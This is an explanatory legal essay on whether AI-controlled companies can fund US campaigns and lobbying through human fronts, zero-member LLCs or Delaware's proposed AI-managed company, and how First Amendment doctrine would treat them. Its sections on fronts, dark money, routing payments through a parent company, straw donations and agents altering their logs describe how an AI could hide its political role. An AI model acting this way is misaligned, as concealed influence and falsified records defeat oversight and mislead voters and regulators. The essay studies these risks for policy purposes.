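# Legal limits on political participation by AI-controlled companies and their human fronts

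## What does it mean for an AI to take part in politics through a company?

An AI-controlled company is one in which an AI system makes the important decisions, regardless of who is in charge on paper. Companies in the United States may spend money on elections and pay people to lobby officials. An AI system that directed a company could therefore, in principle, take part in politics through it, while human officers signed the payments and attended the meetings. Whether the law allows this, and whether anyone would find out, depends on company law, election law, lobbying law and the rules on who must disclose that they own or control a company. Legislators wrote most of those rules with human decision-makers in mind.

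### What a company has that an AI lacks

The law treats an AI system as property. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) explains that an algorithm is not a legal actor, however good it is at gathering information and making decisions. It cannot hold money, sign a lease or bind anyone to a promise. If software runs a warehouse at a profit, the profit belongs to the warehouse's owner.

Several states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee joined them in April 2026 with a law that excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to a summary by the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds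 to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites companies that had made AI-powered robots their chief executives as one reason for the bill.

A company is a legal person, meaning it can hold rights and owe duties separately from the people who own it or work for it. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* dates the first modern example to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company gained the power to own property, make contracts and go to court as a single body. American companies now have many more rights. LoPucki's list includes privacy, legal counsel, protection from unreasonable searches, free speech and, since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, spending on political campaigns.

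Software cannot hold any of these rights, but it can make decisions for a company that does. LoPucki, following the law professor Shawn Bayern, argues that this is nearly equivalent to holding the rights, because whoever or whatever controls a company also exercises the company's rights. The new state laws do not obviously change that. On a plain reading, the Tennessee act establishes that the software is not a person but leaves the company's legal personhood in place.

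### Who decides inside a company

The two common forms of American company divide ownership from management in slightly different ways.

A corporation's shareholders own it and elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and makes the largest decisions. The board appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a treasurer, who run the company day to day and sign on its behalf. A payment to a political group would normally need an officer's signature and, if large, perhaps a board vote. In a small corporation, one person may be the only shareholder, director and officer.

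A limited liability company, or LLC, has fewer fixed parts than a corporation. Its owners, called members, can run the business themselves or appoint a manager, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets out who may decide what. People choose LLCs largely because the owners are not automatically liable for the company's debts, as a supporter of Delaware's AI proposals told the news site Spotlight Delaware.

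Both forms allow one party to own the company, another to make its decisions and another to sign for it. An AI system cannot be the owner, because property cannot own property, so any shares or membership must belong to a human or another legal entity. But software can make the decisions while humans fill every role named in the company's papers, and the filings can still look ordinary.

### Political money and lobbying

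Federal law sorts political money mainly by who receives it and how closely the spender works with a candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) administers the law.

A contribution is money or anything else of value given to a candidate, a party or a political committee, which is a group that raises and spends money to influence elections. A regulation reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw bars corporations from contributing to federal candidates. A corporation can set up its own political action committee (PAC), but the PAC may ask for money only from individuals associated with the corporation, as the FEC explains in *Political Action Committees (PACs)*.

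An independent expenditure is money spent on a message that urges a vote for or against a particular candidate, without coordination with any candidate or party. Corporations may make these expenditures directly. The law sets no limit on the amount, though the spender may have to report it, according to the FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures*.

A super PAC is a political committee that makes only independent expenditures and may therefore take unlimited sums from companies and individuals. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court struck down the limits on contributions to such groups, according to USAFacts' *Super PAC definition*. They must report their donors to the FEC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* says they may not accept money from foreign nationals,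 federal contractors, national banks or federally chartered corporations, but it does not list companies under AI control.

A dark money group is a non-profit or similar body that spends on politics without publicly naming its donors. Many are "social welfare" organizations under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which generally do not have to disclose their donors, according to the policy site PolicyRisk. If a company gives money to such a group and the group passes it to a super PAC, the super PAC's report will list the group as the donor rather than the company.

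Lobbying means trying to influence officials directly, and it can be done without any election spending. Its basic unit in federal law is the lobbying contact, a communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about legislation, rules, policy or nominations. Covered officials include members of Congress, their staff and senior people in the executive branch. A company can employ its own lobbyists or hire an outside firm.

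### Three degrees of AI control

Suppose a small freight broker, organized as an LLC, uses an AI system to price and book loads. Congress is considering a trucking bill that would lower the company's costs, and the company sends $200,000 to a super PAC that supports the bill's sponsor. The AI's part in that payment could take any of these forms:

1. The AI advises and humans usually follow. The system recommends the payment in a memo. The company's human manager reads it, as she reads all such memos, some of which she turns down, and this time she approves.
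2. The AI decides and a human front signs. The system settles the recipient, the amount and the date, and the manager authorizes the transfer because she authorizes whatever reaches her. A human front is a person who holds the office or signs the documents while the AI makes the decision. She may know that her instructions come from software. She may equally believe that they come from an owner whom she has only ever dealt with by email.
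3. The AI is the formal manager. The company's own papers name the AI system as the one that runs it, and the payment goes out on its authority.

Here, a company is AI-controlled if an AI makes its decisions, with or without a human front. An AI that only gives advice does not control the company, but the boundary is unclear and depends more on people's habits than on any document. A manager who can refuse the AI's recommendations, and sometimes does, is taking advice. If a manager has approved four hundred recommendations in a row without opening the attachments, the AI is deciding, even though she keeps every legal power to stop it. An outsider with the company's records might be unable to tell these two managers apart.

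LoPucki's term "algorithmic entity" is narrower. It applies only where the algorithm makes the company's decisions without human participation and no human can still modify the algorithm. A freight broker whose founder could still switch off its AI would fall outside his definition, even if the AI had chosen every political payment the company ever made. The definition does cover companies with human directors if the directors only carry out the algorithm's instructions.

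LoPucki also gives reason to think that willing fronts would be easy to find. Offshore company havens have a trade in nominee directors, who lend their names to a board and do as their principal tells them. He cites press reports of two people who were each listed as director of more than 4,000 companies, and sample contracts under which the nominee acts only on written instructions. Directors have a legal duty to use their own judgment for the good of the company. LoPucki concedes that nominees who simply obey breach this duty in almost every jurisdiction, but he says the practice is common and works. The customers in his examples are human, but a nominee who takes written instructions from someone he never meets has little way of checking whether that person is human.

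Formal management by an AI is the rarest of the three arrangements, the most legally novel, and the easiest to see. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a draft bill for an Artificial Intelligence Company, which would have an AI agent as its manager. Each such company would have to tell the parties it deals with that it is an authorized test entity. A human front needs only an ordinary LLC, which would make no such disclosure, so fronts are the harder case for political spending.

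### Why an AI might prefer lawful influence

An AI system instructed to maximize profit could end up funding campaigns without having political ambitions of its own, since lower taxes and lighter rules raise profit. Human-run companies lobby for the same reason. The political aims might also come from a founder. LoPucki lists several motives for setting up an algorithmic entity, including promoting the founder's products, harassing the founder's opponents and expressing a dead person's political views.

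Software cannot go to prison, so it is less obvious why such a system would do this lawfully. LoPucki's answer is that an algorithm needs a legal identity to do ordinary business, and a company provides one without breaking any law. Without a company, an algorithm could encrypt people's data and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it could not then use the money to rent an office, open a bank account or sue someone who cheated it. A false human identity would work for a while, but creating one is fraud, and it could always be discovered. When LoPucki wrote, forming a company took as little as an hour in some places and cost as little as seventy dollars. He adds that criminal dealings are complicated, risky and inefficient, and that criminals themselves want access to the legitimate economy.

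The argument also applies to politics, where it is arguably stronger. Victims of theft and fraud complain to the police and to their banks, but the recipient of a lawful payment to a super PAC is grateful for it, and the banks and lawyers who handle it have no reason to object. The company can make such a payment at every election. Exposure is also less damaging to the company. If a fraud is discovered, the company may lose the money and its accounts, whereas a lawful payment still stands after it is discovered, though it may embarrass the recipient.

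LoPucki, though, expects algorithmic entities to have their greatest comparative advantage in crime, since they are harder to catch than humans and impossible to punish. The two claims are compatible, because an AI might outdo human rivals by the widest margin in crime and still achieve more of its aims lawfully. It could also combine the two approaches. Companies are a standard tool for laundering money, and stolen funds could pass through one and come out as an ordinary-looking political payment. All of this is reasoning from 2018 about incentives. It shows that a lawful route would be attractive to a system with goals and some foresight, but not how often any real system would take it.

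Bayern doubts that a company without humans adds much to what an AI can do. By LoPucki's account, Bayern holds that an autonomous system can already do most of what the law allows a person to do if it has one willing collaborator who is a legal person. LoPucki replies that collaborators have scruples, fear prison and are slow to recruit, so an AI that can act without them is more dangerous. His reply is persuasive about violent crime, but Bayern's point seems stronger for campaign money and lobbying, because few people would have scruples about signing a lawful payment and the AI would need only one compliant manager.

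### Whether it is lawful, whether it must be disclosed, whether anyone would notice

Discussions of AI and political money tend to treat these three questions as one, but they can have different answers. The freight broker is an example, if it is now a corporation whose AI system makes the decisions and whose human officers sign the documents.

Suppose an AI-controlled company buys advertisements that urge people to vote for a senator, without consulting her campaign. Corporations may lawfully do this, but they must report the spending if it exceeds $250 for a given election in a calendar year, under a regulation that the legal database Casemine reproduces. This duty depends on the amount spent and is the same whether a human or an AI system chose the senator, so the public can learn about the spending without learning who made the decision.

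If the corporation gives the same sum to a dark money group, the gift may be just as lawful, and the public will generally not learn even that the corporation was the donor.

If the system has the corporation pay bonuses to ten employees, on the understanding that each will pass the money to the senator's campaign, the contributions are straw donations. Federal law forbids these because they are made in the name of someone other than their true source. The campaign's report will list only the ten employees as donors. Unless an employee talks or someone at a bank spots the pattern, the illegal payments may attract less attention than the lawful advertisements did.

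The AI is even harder to notice than the money. A company controlled by an algorithm can employ people to open its accounts, meet its customers and appear for it in court, so LoPucki thinks it might be "virtually indistinguishable" from a company controlled by humans.

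## Can an AI lawfully run a company?

No general rule of American company law stops a company from following an AI system's decisions, as long as humans hold the offices the law reserves for them. The freight broker's manager can approve whatever the software recommends without making the company unlawful. Since 2014, law professors have argued over a harder case, a company with no humans in it. Delaware is now considering a company form with an AI as its official manager.

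### The LLC with no members

The best-known route to a company without humans comes from Bayern, who set it out in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). It depends on the freedom that LLC statutes give founders to write their own rules, and it takes three steps:

1. A human forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must act as a particular piece of software determines. The agreement might oblige the company to pay any bill that the software approves, for example.
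3. She withdraws, leaving the company with no members.

If this works, the company keeps its bank account and contracts, the software controls what the company does, and no human has the power to rewrite the agreement.

State law may dissolve a company that has no members. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern argues that a founder can override this rule in the operating agreement, because it is not on the act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change. Delaware's LLC statute is stricter. It dissolves a company with no members unless someone joins within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. A founder could set a very long period, but a judge might well refuse to treat a grace period as permission to have no members forever.

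Bayern has a fallback for states where the argument fails. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both, leaving each as the other's only member. Neither company ever lacks a member, so the dissolution rule never applies.

Others object that courts would refuse to allow such a company even if the statutes permit it, because company law exists to serve humans or because judges would find the idea alarming. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answers that these objections rest on moral and policy assumptions and do not address the statutory text. He is probably right that a judge would need some basis in the text. But judges also consider a statute's purpose, and no case about such a company appears to have come before a court.

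The third step is unnecessary for an AI to control a company's political money. If the founder stays on as the member and never intervenes, the AI makes the same decisions and the company's legal existence is not in doubt. The zero-member LLC matters mainly to a founder who wants to ensure that nobody, including herself, can later stop the software.

### Why LoPucki thinks states could not prevent it

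LoPucki accepts Bayern's argument and identifies four features of company law that make algorithmic entities possible and hard to stop:

- Algorithms can lawfully have exclusive control of American LLCs and of most other types of company in most countries.
- A company can move from one state's or country's law to another's quickly and easily.
- Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they charter, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller.
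- States compete for company registrations, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can leave, so no single government can enforce limits on algorithmic control.

The claim about lawful control is the least secure because it depends on untested readings like Bayern's, while the claim about competition has held up better. Fees and taxes from companies bring Delaware more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Texas and Nevada have been drawing companies away, according to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026). Delaware's Secretary of State has indicated that the state's proposal is partly motivated by income from AI-run companies. The investor Mark Cuban has urged governors who want more revenue to let anyone incorporate using an AI agent, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Argentina's government has sent its congress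 a bill to allow companies with no shareholders, though a human would remain responsible for the debts, according to The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026).

LoPucki's point about moving applies less to federal elections. A company that moves its incorporation from Delaware to Nevada changes the law that governs its internal affairs, but the same federal rules determine what it may give to a candidate for Congress.

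### Offices that only a human can hold

Delaware's General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person (a human), so an AI cannot sit on the board of a Delaware corporation. But a human director who always votes as the software recommends still satisfies this rule. She may be breaching her duty to use her own judgment, but that is mainly a wrong against the company and its shareholders. If the shareholders are content with the software's decisions, they have little reason to sue.

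The rules for LLC managers are looser. Delaware's LLC statute allows any "person" to be a manager and defines "person" to include companies and trusts as well as humans. Software falls outside that definition, so an ordinary Delaware LLC cannot appoint an AI as its manager in the statutory sense. But the operating agreement can name a human or a company as manager and require that manager to follow the software's instructions.

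Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC, because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, GovTech reported. She later wrote the case for the AIC with John Nay. They recall that Nay had argued in *Science* in 2023 that nothing in the laws of several states clearly prevents an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. The two positions are compatible because a human can file the papers and an AI can then run the business, as in Bayern's three steps.

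Wyoming has gone further than most states in giving software a formal role. In 2021 it created a type of LLC called a decentralized autonomous organization, which can run partly on smart contracts, blockchain programs that carry out agreed rules automatically. The original statute let such a company declare itself "algorithmically managed" and give its smart contracts the power to manage it, provided that someone could update them. Since amendments in 2022, management has belonged to the members, or to the members and the smart contracts together. Under that wording, software can share in management but cannot manage alone. According to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026), several states have laws for blockchain-based businesses, but Delaware's proposal is unusual in naming AI agents as managers.

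### Delaware's draft

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated June 2, would give each Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) an AI manager and exactly one member. AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which a state committee may exempt participants from particular state rules. Each trial could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

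The draft rules out Bayern's arrangements. An AIC dissolves when it has no member, and one AIC cannot be a member of another, so two AICs could not own each other. The draft is less strict about who controls the member. Its company law chapter allows a human member, but its sandbox chapter admits only entities, so on a plain reading every AIC in the trial would belong to another Delaware company. That company would have to name a human contact, but the draft does not require humans to make the company's decisions, so an ordinary LLC controlled by an AI could apply with a human front as its contact.

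An AIC would be easy to recognize. Its name would have to include "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation such as "AIC". Its certificate of formation, a public record, would name the member, declare that an AI agent manages the business, and include a reasonably detailed statement of purpose describing what the company does. AICs could test their services only with other entities, not directly with individual consumers.

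The Delaware General Assembly's draft would require the AI to document every action in a signed record, though an electronic mark would count as a signature. Much of the law depends on what someone knew or intended, which has long made it hard to hold software responsible. The draft addresses this by presuming that the AI and the company know any fact that the AI possesses or can derive from its training and abilities. It also presumes that the AI intended its own acts, any acts it directed others to carry out, and the reasonably foreseeable consequences. According to Fasken, it is uncertain how these presumptions would work in practice. Because they would be state law, a federal court would probably not have to apply them when deciding whether a company had knowingly broken federal election law.

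The public would not see most of this evidence, because Delaware's freedom-of-information law would not cover records that participants submit to the sandbox authorities. Quinn notes that this exemption raises a question about transparency and accountability. The authorities could share the records with federal agencies and grand juries, so the FEC might be able to obtain an AIC's log of a political payment even though a journalist could not.

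### Could an AIC spend money on politics?

The Delaware General Assembly's draft does not mention campaign contributions, election spending or lobbying, so whether an AIC may engage in them depends on the draft's general terms. Under those terms, an AIC may have any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not it seeks a profit, and may do anything "necessary or convenient" to carry on its activities within its statement of purpose.

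On a plain reading, an AIC whose approved purpose is political advocacy could spend money on politics within the limits that apply to other companies. It is less clear whether an AIC set up to broker freight could do so. It could argue that supporting a friendly senator is convenient for the business, but the official who runs the sandbox could decide that the payment fell outside the company's purpose and suspend the test. The member would also lose its liability protection if it allowed the company to conduct business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

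An AIC that gave directly to a super PAC would reveal the AI's role, because the letters "AIC" would appear beside the payment in the super PAC's list of donors. But the draft allows the AI agent to decide when to distribute profits to the member, an ordinary corporation or LLC. The member could then make a political payment under its own name, and the donor list would not mention AI. The straw-donor rules would determine whether the AIC was the true source of the payment.

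### Supporters, critics and Congress

Supporters argue that AI-run commerce is coming whether or not states approve. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write that a ban would probably fail, and that without a legal way to operate in the United States, the activity would move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. Legal recognition gives people a company to sue and makes the AI's conduct traceable. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, says Delaware would be "irresponsible to ignore this" given its position in company law, according to the public broadcaster WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*.

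The critics focus on liability. David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worries about outsourcing liability. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY there was no overall plan to deal with the harm such companies might cause. TechRadar reported that Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects an "overly generous liability shield". State Representative Frank Burns thinks the shield will encourage companies to use riskier models, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026).

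Fasken describes two further criticisms that bear more directly on political spending. The first is that fear of losing their job, reputation or liberty deters people in business from wrongdoing, but an AIC might have nobody who could suffer those losses. The second is that the sandbox relies on the AI's own log, and agents have altered records in recent security incidents. If an agent can change its log, the log is weak evidence of why it made a payment.

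Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the proposal, told WHYY that those incidents involved technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware is proposing a supervised legal framework. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is sound, but Delaware's framework would still depend on technical controls and honest records.

In arguing for transparency, supporters also assume that AI-run businesses will choose to become AICs. A founder who wants legal certainty might accept the disclosure rules, but one who wants to influence politics quietly could use an ordinary LLC instead.

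On October 26, 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer asking for documents about the proposal going back to January 2025. The request covers exchanges with consultants and "internal AI chat logs", according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies*. Comer fears that the AIC could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for harm, and that hidden interests could use the rules to shut out competitors. He also objects to the secrecy around the state's partnership with Norm AI, the company Nay runs. WHYY does not report any concern from him about political spending by AICs.

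Comer set a deadline of November 9. Delaware Public Media reported that Meyer questioned the timing, five days before an election, and said the state would wait "till the political winds die down". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats then won the House, so Comer will presumably lose the chair in January.

Delaware's legislature returns the same month. The bill was still a draft on November 19 and had not been introduced, according to Quinn. Representative Krista Griffith told Delaware Public Media that in late October the state's wider AI Commission still had questions about the bill and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. Because the bill imposes a tax, it would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each chamber to pass.

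### Laws that deny AI personhood or bar it from office

Other states, by contrast, are moving to deny AI legal personhood. Under Idaho's law, AI, animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment cannot have personhood. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI. Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, as filed for the 2026 session, would also deny AI personhood. Like Tennessee's act, these measures do not change a company's own legal personhood.

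Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director or manager of a company, or in any similar role, and would void any such appointment. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. Missouri legislators have proposed a nearly identical ban. Such a law would prohibit an AI from formally managing a company, at least one formed in the state that passed it. It is less certain that Ohio could apply the ban to an AI-controlled company formed in Delaware, because courts usually leave a company's internal management to the law of the state where it was formed.

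These bans would have much less effect on a company in which the AI decides and a human signs. A court might conclude that software that makes every important decision serves in a "similar role" to a manager. But the Ohio bill's remedy is to void the AI's appointment, and a company with a human front has not appointed the AI to any position. Its human manager holds a valid appointment, and her signature binds the company. On a plain reading, neither the personhood laws nor the bans on holding office apply to a human front. A law that did would have to define when a person has stopped making her own decisions, and someone would have to prove that the manager had stopped making hers.

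### How close real businesses have come

The documented examples of AI-run businesses are small public experiments. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the company let its Claude model run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month that year. Claude chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while people from the AI safety company Andon Labs did the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into giving discounts.

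At Andon Market, a small San Francisco store that opened in April 2026, an AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, hires employees and writes monthly updates for the store's blog, according to Quinn. Luna still needs humans or companies to sign for it. The store is therefore close to the arrangement in which an AI decides and a human signs, except that its organizers advertise the AI's role.

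Neither business meets LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity, because both began as experiments under human organizers who could change or end them. Still, the practical obstacle to a political payment is small. An AI that can hire staff and set prices could also choose a super PAC and ask an officer to send it money, which is simpler than running a shop at a profit.

The published accounts of these two businesses describe retail work and mention no political payments. That is weak evidence about AI-controlled companies in general, because the people behind public experiments want others to know that an AI is in charge. A company with a human front might not disclose that, and if it had already given money to a super PAC, the super PAC's report would list it as an ordinary corporate donor.

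## Does the First Amendment protect political spending by a company that no human directs?

No court appears to have decided this question. Federal election law treats an AI-controlled company like any other, so a court would face the question only if Congress or a state tried to stop such companies from spending on elections and one of them sued. The company would argue that the law violated its freedom of speech. The Supreme Court treats spending on political messages as a form of speech, and since 1978 it has mostly protected such spending by companies.

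In Supreme Court opinions, justices have made three arguments for protecting companies' political spending: a company is an association of citizens, who keep their rights when they act together; the public benefits from hearing what companies have to say; and the government may not pick which speakers take part in political debate. The justices had human-run companies in mind. The association argument weakens if an AI makes the company's decisions, and it fails if the company also has no human owners. The public-benefit argument depends much less on who is behind the message.

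### *Bellotti* and speech that informs the public

In 1976, Massachusetts voters were due to decide whether to allow a graduated income tax. Two banks and three other companies, including Gillette, wanted to pay for publicity against it. A state law made this a crime. Companies could spend money on a ballot question only if the question materially affected their business, and under the law a question solely about taxing individuals never did. An officer who broke the law could go to prison for up to a year.

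The state's highest court upheld the law, reasoning that a corporation's speech rights come from its property rights and so cover only matters that affect its business. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, 5–4, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that the state court should have asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment was meant to protect. He declined to decide whether corporations have the same speech rights as people. He concluded that debate about a tax was plainly protected speech, and that its capacity to inform the public did not depend on who was speaking.

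Justice Byron White, dissenting in the case, suggested that the First Amendment gives less protection to ideas that are not the product of "individual choice", which would include a message selected by software. Powell replied in a footnote that White's principle would also weaken protection for newspaper editorials and everything else that people publish through a corporation. That reply gives an AI-controlled company only limited help, because an AI's message, unlike an editorial produced by several people, may have no human author.

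Powell also left open the possibility that a restriction might be acceptable for corporations even if it would be unacceptable for individuals, and he wrote that a right to speak about a referendum implied no similar right in elections for public office. He noted that corporations lack certain "purely personal" rights, such as the privilege against self-incrimination, because the historic function of those rights is to protect individuals. Shapiro, in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti 435 U.S. 765 (1978)*, describes the decision as the first to hold explicitly that free speech is not a purely personal right. Powell added that the Constitution limits how states can define their corporations' rights, which matters for the Montana and Hawaii laws on the powers of artificial persons.

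### How *Citizens United* replaced *Austin*

For twenty years a different rule governed elections for office. In *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce* (1990), a business group wanted to use its general funds for a newspaper advertisement supporting a candidate, which was a felony under Michigan law. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, reasoning that the corporate form helps companies build up huge sums that have "little or no correlation to the public's support" for their political ideas, and that this money could distort elections.

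Justice William Brennan had already made a similar point in 1986, quoted in *Dependence Corruption and Democracy* (Laufer, 2024). An individual's gift to a cause is a rough sign of support for it, but a company's treasury reflects the economic decisions of investors and customers, who may care nothing for its politics. Brennan's point would apply more strongly to an AI-controlled company, since its money might not reflect any human's political views. If *Austin* were still the law, a legislature could fairly easily defend a ban on election spending by such companies.

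*Citizens United* overruled *Austin v. Michigan Chamber of Commerce*. A non-profit corporation had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to offer it through video-on-demand shortly before the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from using their general funds for messages that urged a vote for or against a candidate, or for broadcasts that merely named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. The Court struck down both bans 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission*.

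Justice Anthony Kennedy made all three arguments for corporate speech in his majority opinion in *Citizens United v. FEC, 558 U.S. 310 (2010)*, available on Justia. He wrote that the government may not punish "associations of citizens" for political speech, that voters must be free to get information from diverse sources, and that laws favoring some speakers over others are often a way to control what people say. He rejected *Austin*'s concern about distortion, reasoning that all speakers, including rich individuals and newspapers, use money made in the marketplace. He accepted preventing corruption as a valid reason to limit political money, but held that spending without a candidate's involvement does not corrupt. The ban on corporate contributions to candidates survived because the case did not involve it.

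### The company as an association of citizens

Justice Antonin Scalia extended the association argument in a concurring opinion. He accepted that the Bill of Rights sets out the rights of "individual men and women", not of "trees or polar bears". But he argued that a person's right to speak includes the right to speak together with others, and that a business corporation is one way to do that. Justice John Paul Stevens objected in dissent that corporations are not human and so cannot speak. Scalia answered that a corporation's authorized spokesman is a human being, who speaks for the human beings who formed it.

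If the freight broker's AI only advises and the company's manager decides for herself, this argument applies in full. Advice from software changes the company's rights no more than advice from a consultant would.

The case is harder if the AI decides and a human front signs. The company still has human owners, and Kennedy did not require owners to have chosen the message, which those of a large corporation seldom do. The freight broker's lawyers could argue that an owner who leaves politics to software uses her rights as fully as one who leaves it to a hired manager. But Scalia wrote that only human beings have the power to publish thoughts, and the thoughts a human front passes on may be neither hers nor the owner's. It is doubtful that his answer to Stevens, which covers a spokesman for people, also covers a spokesman for software.

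Making the AI the formal manager would not settle the matter either way, because the argument depends on who the company's owners or members are. An AIC in Delaware's trial would belong to another company, so a court looking for citizens would have to examine who owns that parent company, and perhaps who owns the parent's owner. Bayern's zero-member LLC could not rely on this argument, because a company with no members is not an association of anyone.

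In *The First Amendment Does Not Protect Replicants* (2021), Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig argues that the Constitution does not protect what "replicants" say, and that legislatures should be free to decide how to treat it. He defines replicants as machines that choose what to say in ways nobody can plausibly trace to a human beforehand, unlike ordinary software, whose output reflects choices its makers built in.

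Powell's answer to White is also a good answer to Lessig. Large organizations constantly issue statements that no single person wrote or foresaw, and courts protect them anyway. Lessig can respond that each person on a drafting committee contributes some human judgment, whereas a replicant's owner may contribute none. The dispute is then over how much human direction is enough. An owner who tells her system to support a particular senator has plainly chosen the message. If she tells it only to raise profits, and three years later it picks a senator she has never heard of, the choice is much harder to call hers.

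### Who inside the company may use the right

Even if a company has speech rights because of its owners, it does not follow that whoever runs the company may use them. Tom Moore argues this about human boards in *Citizens United Gave Corporations, But Not Their Boards, the Authority To Spend*, a report published by the Center for American Progress. He makes the argument in two steps:

1. On Kennedy's reasoning, a business corporation's right to spend on elections comes from its shareholders who are American citizens. Each citizen brings the same right, however many shares she owns.
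2. A board's authority comes from votes that shareholders cast in proportion to their shares. Those votes can authorize business decisions, but they cannot hand over political rights that the shareholders hold equally.

Moore gives the example of a corporation with three citizen shareholders who own one share, a thousand shares and a million shares. In an ordinary vote, the largest owner always wins. He argues that each shareholder should get one vote on political spending, so the two smaller owners could outvote the largest. He concludes that corporate boards have never had the authority to spend on candidate elections. He also cites Ellen Weintraub, who inferred while on the FEC that if a corporation's rights come from its citizen shareholders, the limits on foreign shareholders' rights should pass to the corporation too.

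If Moore is right, an AI that fills the board's role has no better claim than the board had, and human directors who approve whatever it recommends cannot give it a power they lack. But his argument does not always count against the AI. The single American owner of an LLC holds all the shares and all the political rights, so the mismatch he describes does not arise. She could presumably let software choose her company's political payments, much as she could leave them to a campaign consultant. Moore's remedy could also help an AI-controlled corporation. If its citizen shareholders, with one vote each, voted for a political program the AI had drafted, humans would have made the decision.

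Moore's main difficulty is that the Court seems to have accepted ordinary board control. Powell wrote that shareholders can decide whether their corporation joins public debate through the "procedures of corporate democracy", which include electing the board, and Kennedy repeated the phrase. Kennedy also remarked that lawmakers could explore other ways to protect shareholders, which Moore reads as an invitation to change those procedures. No court appears to have adopted Moore's theory.

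Stevens thought the Court put too much faith in shareholders, who have little practical power over management. They could have even less if an AI ran the company. Shareholders can replace a director who backs candidates they oppose, but this changes little if the new director follows the same software. A zero-member LLC would have no owners who could vote to replace the software.

Jonathan Macey, a Yale law professor, and Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, both quoted by Moore, raise a more basic objection. They reject the idea that a corporation is an association of its shareholders, because the purpose of incorporating is to create a legal entity separate from its creators, investors and managers. They use this to argue that the Court should not have extended *Citizens United* to business corporations. But if a court accepted their account of company law and kept the speech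 right, the right would belong to the company itself. It would then matter less whether there were any citizens behind the company, and even a zero-member LLC might have a claim.

### The public's interest in hearing the message

Powell's reasoning in *Bellotti* offers an AI-controlled company better support, because it starts from the value of the speech. Wachob's *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (2018), published by an advocacy group that opposes limits on political speech, describes the case as protecting a right to hear others. Suppose the freight broker buys an advertisement explaining how the trucking bill would affect freight prices. A voter learns the same facts from it whether a manager chose the advertisement, a human front approved it unread, or the company's papers name the AI as manager, even if the company has no human owners.

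Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson apply similar reasoning to chatbots in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). They argue that the First Amendment protects much AI output because people have a right to receive it and to use it in their own speech, and because the companies that make the programs have rights too. They do not claim that the programs themselves have rights. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) gives some support to the argument from recipients' rights. The Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request communist propaganda from abroad before the post office would deliver it. The Court relied on the recipients' rights and did not need to decide whether the foreign senders had any.

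Listeners' rights give only limited protection to a speaker that has no speech rights of its own. In *Bluman v. FEC* (2011), a federal court upheld the ban on election spending by foreign nationals, even though American voters might have learned something from their advertisements. In his summary of *Bellotti*, Shapiro writes that where there is a willing speaker, the First Amendment may protect that speaker for society's sake. To meet that condition, an AI-controlled company would have to show that it was a willing speaker even though no human in it had wanted to say anything. It could answer that it is a legal person, that it paid for the message through its normal procedures, and that courts do not usually ask what anyone inside a company privately wanted.

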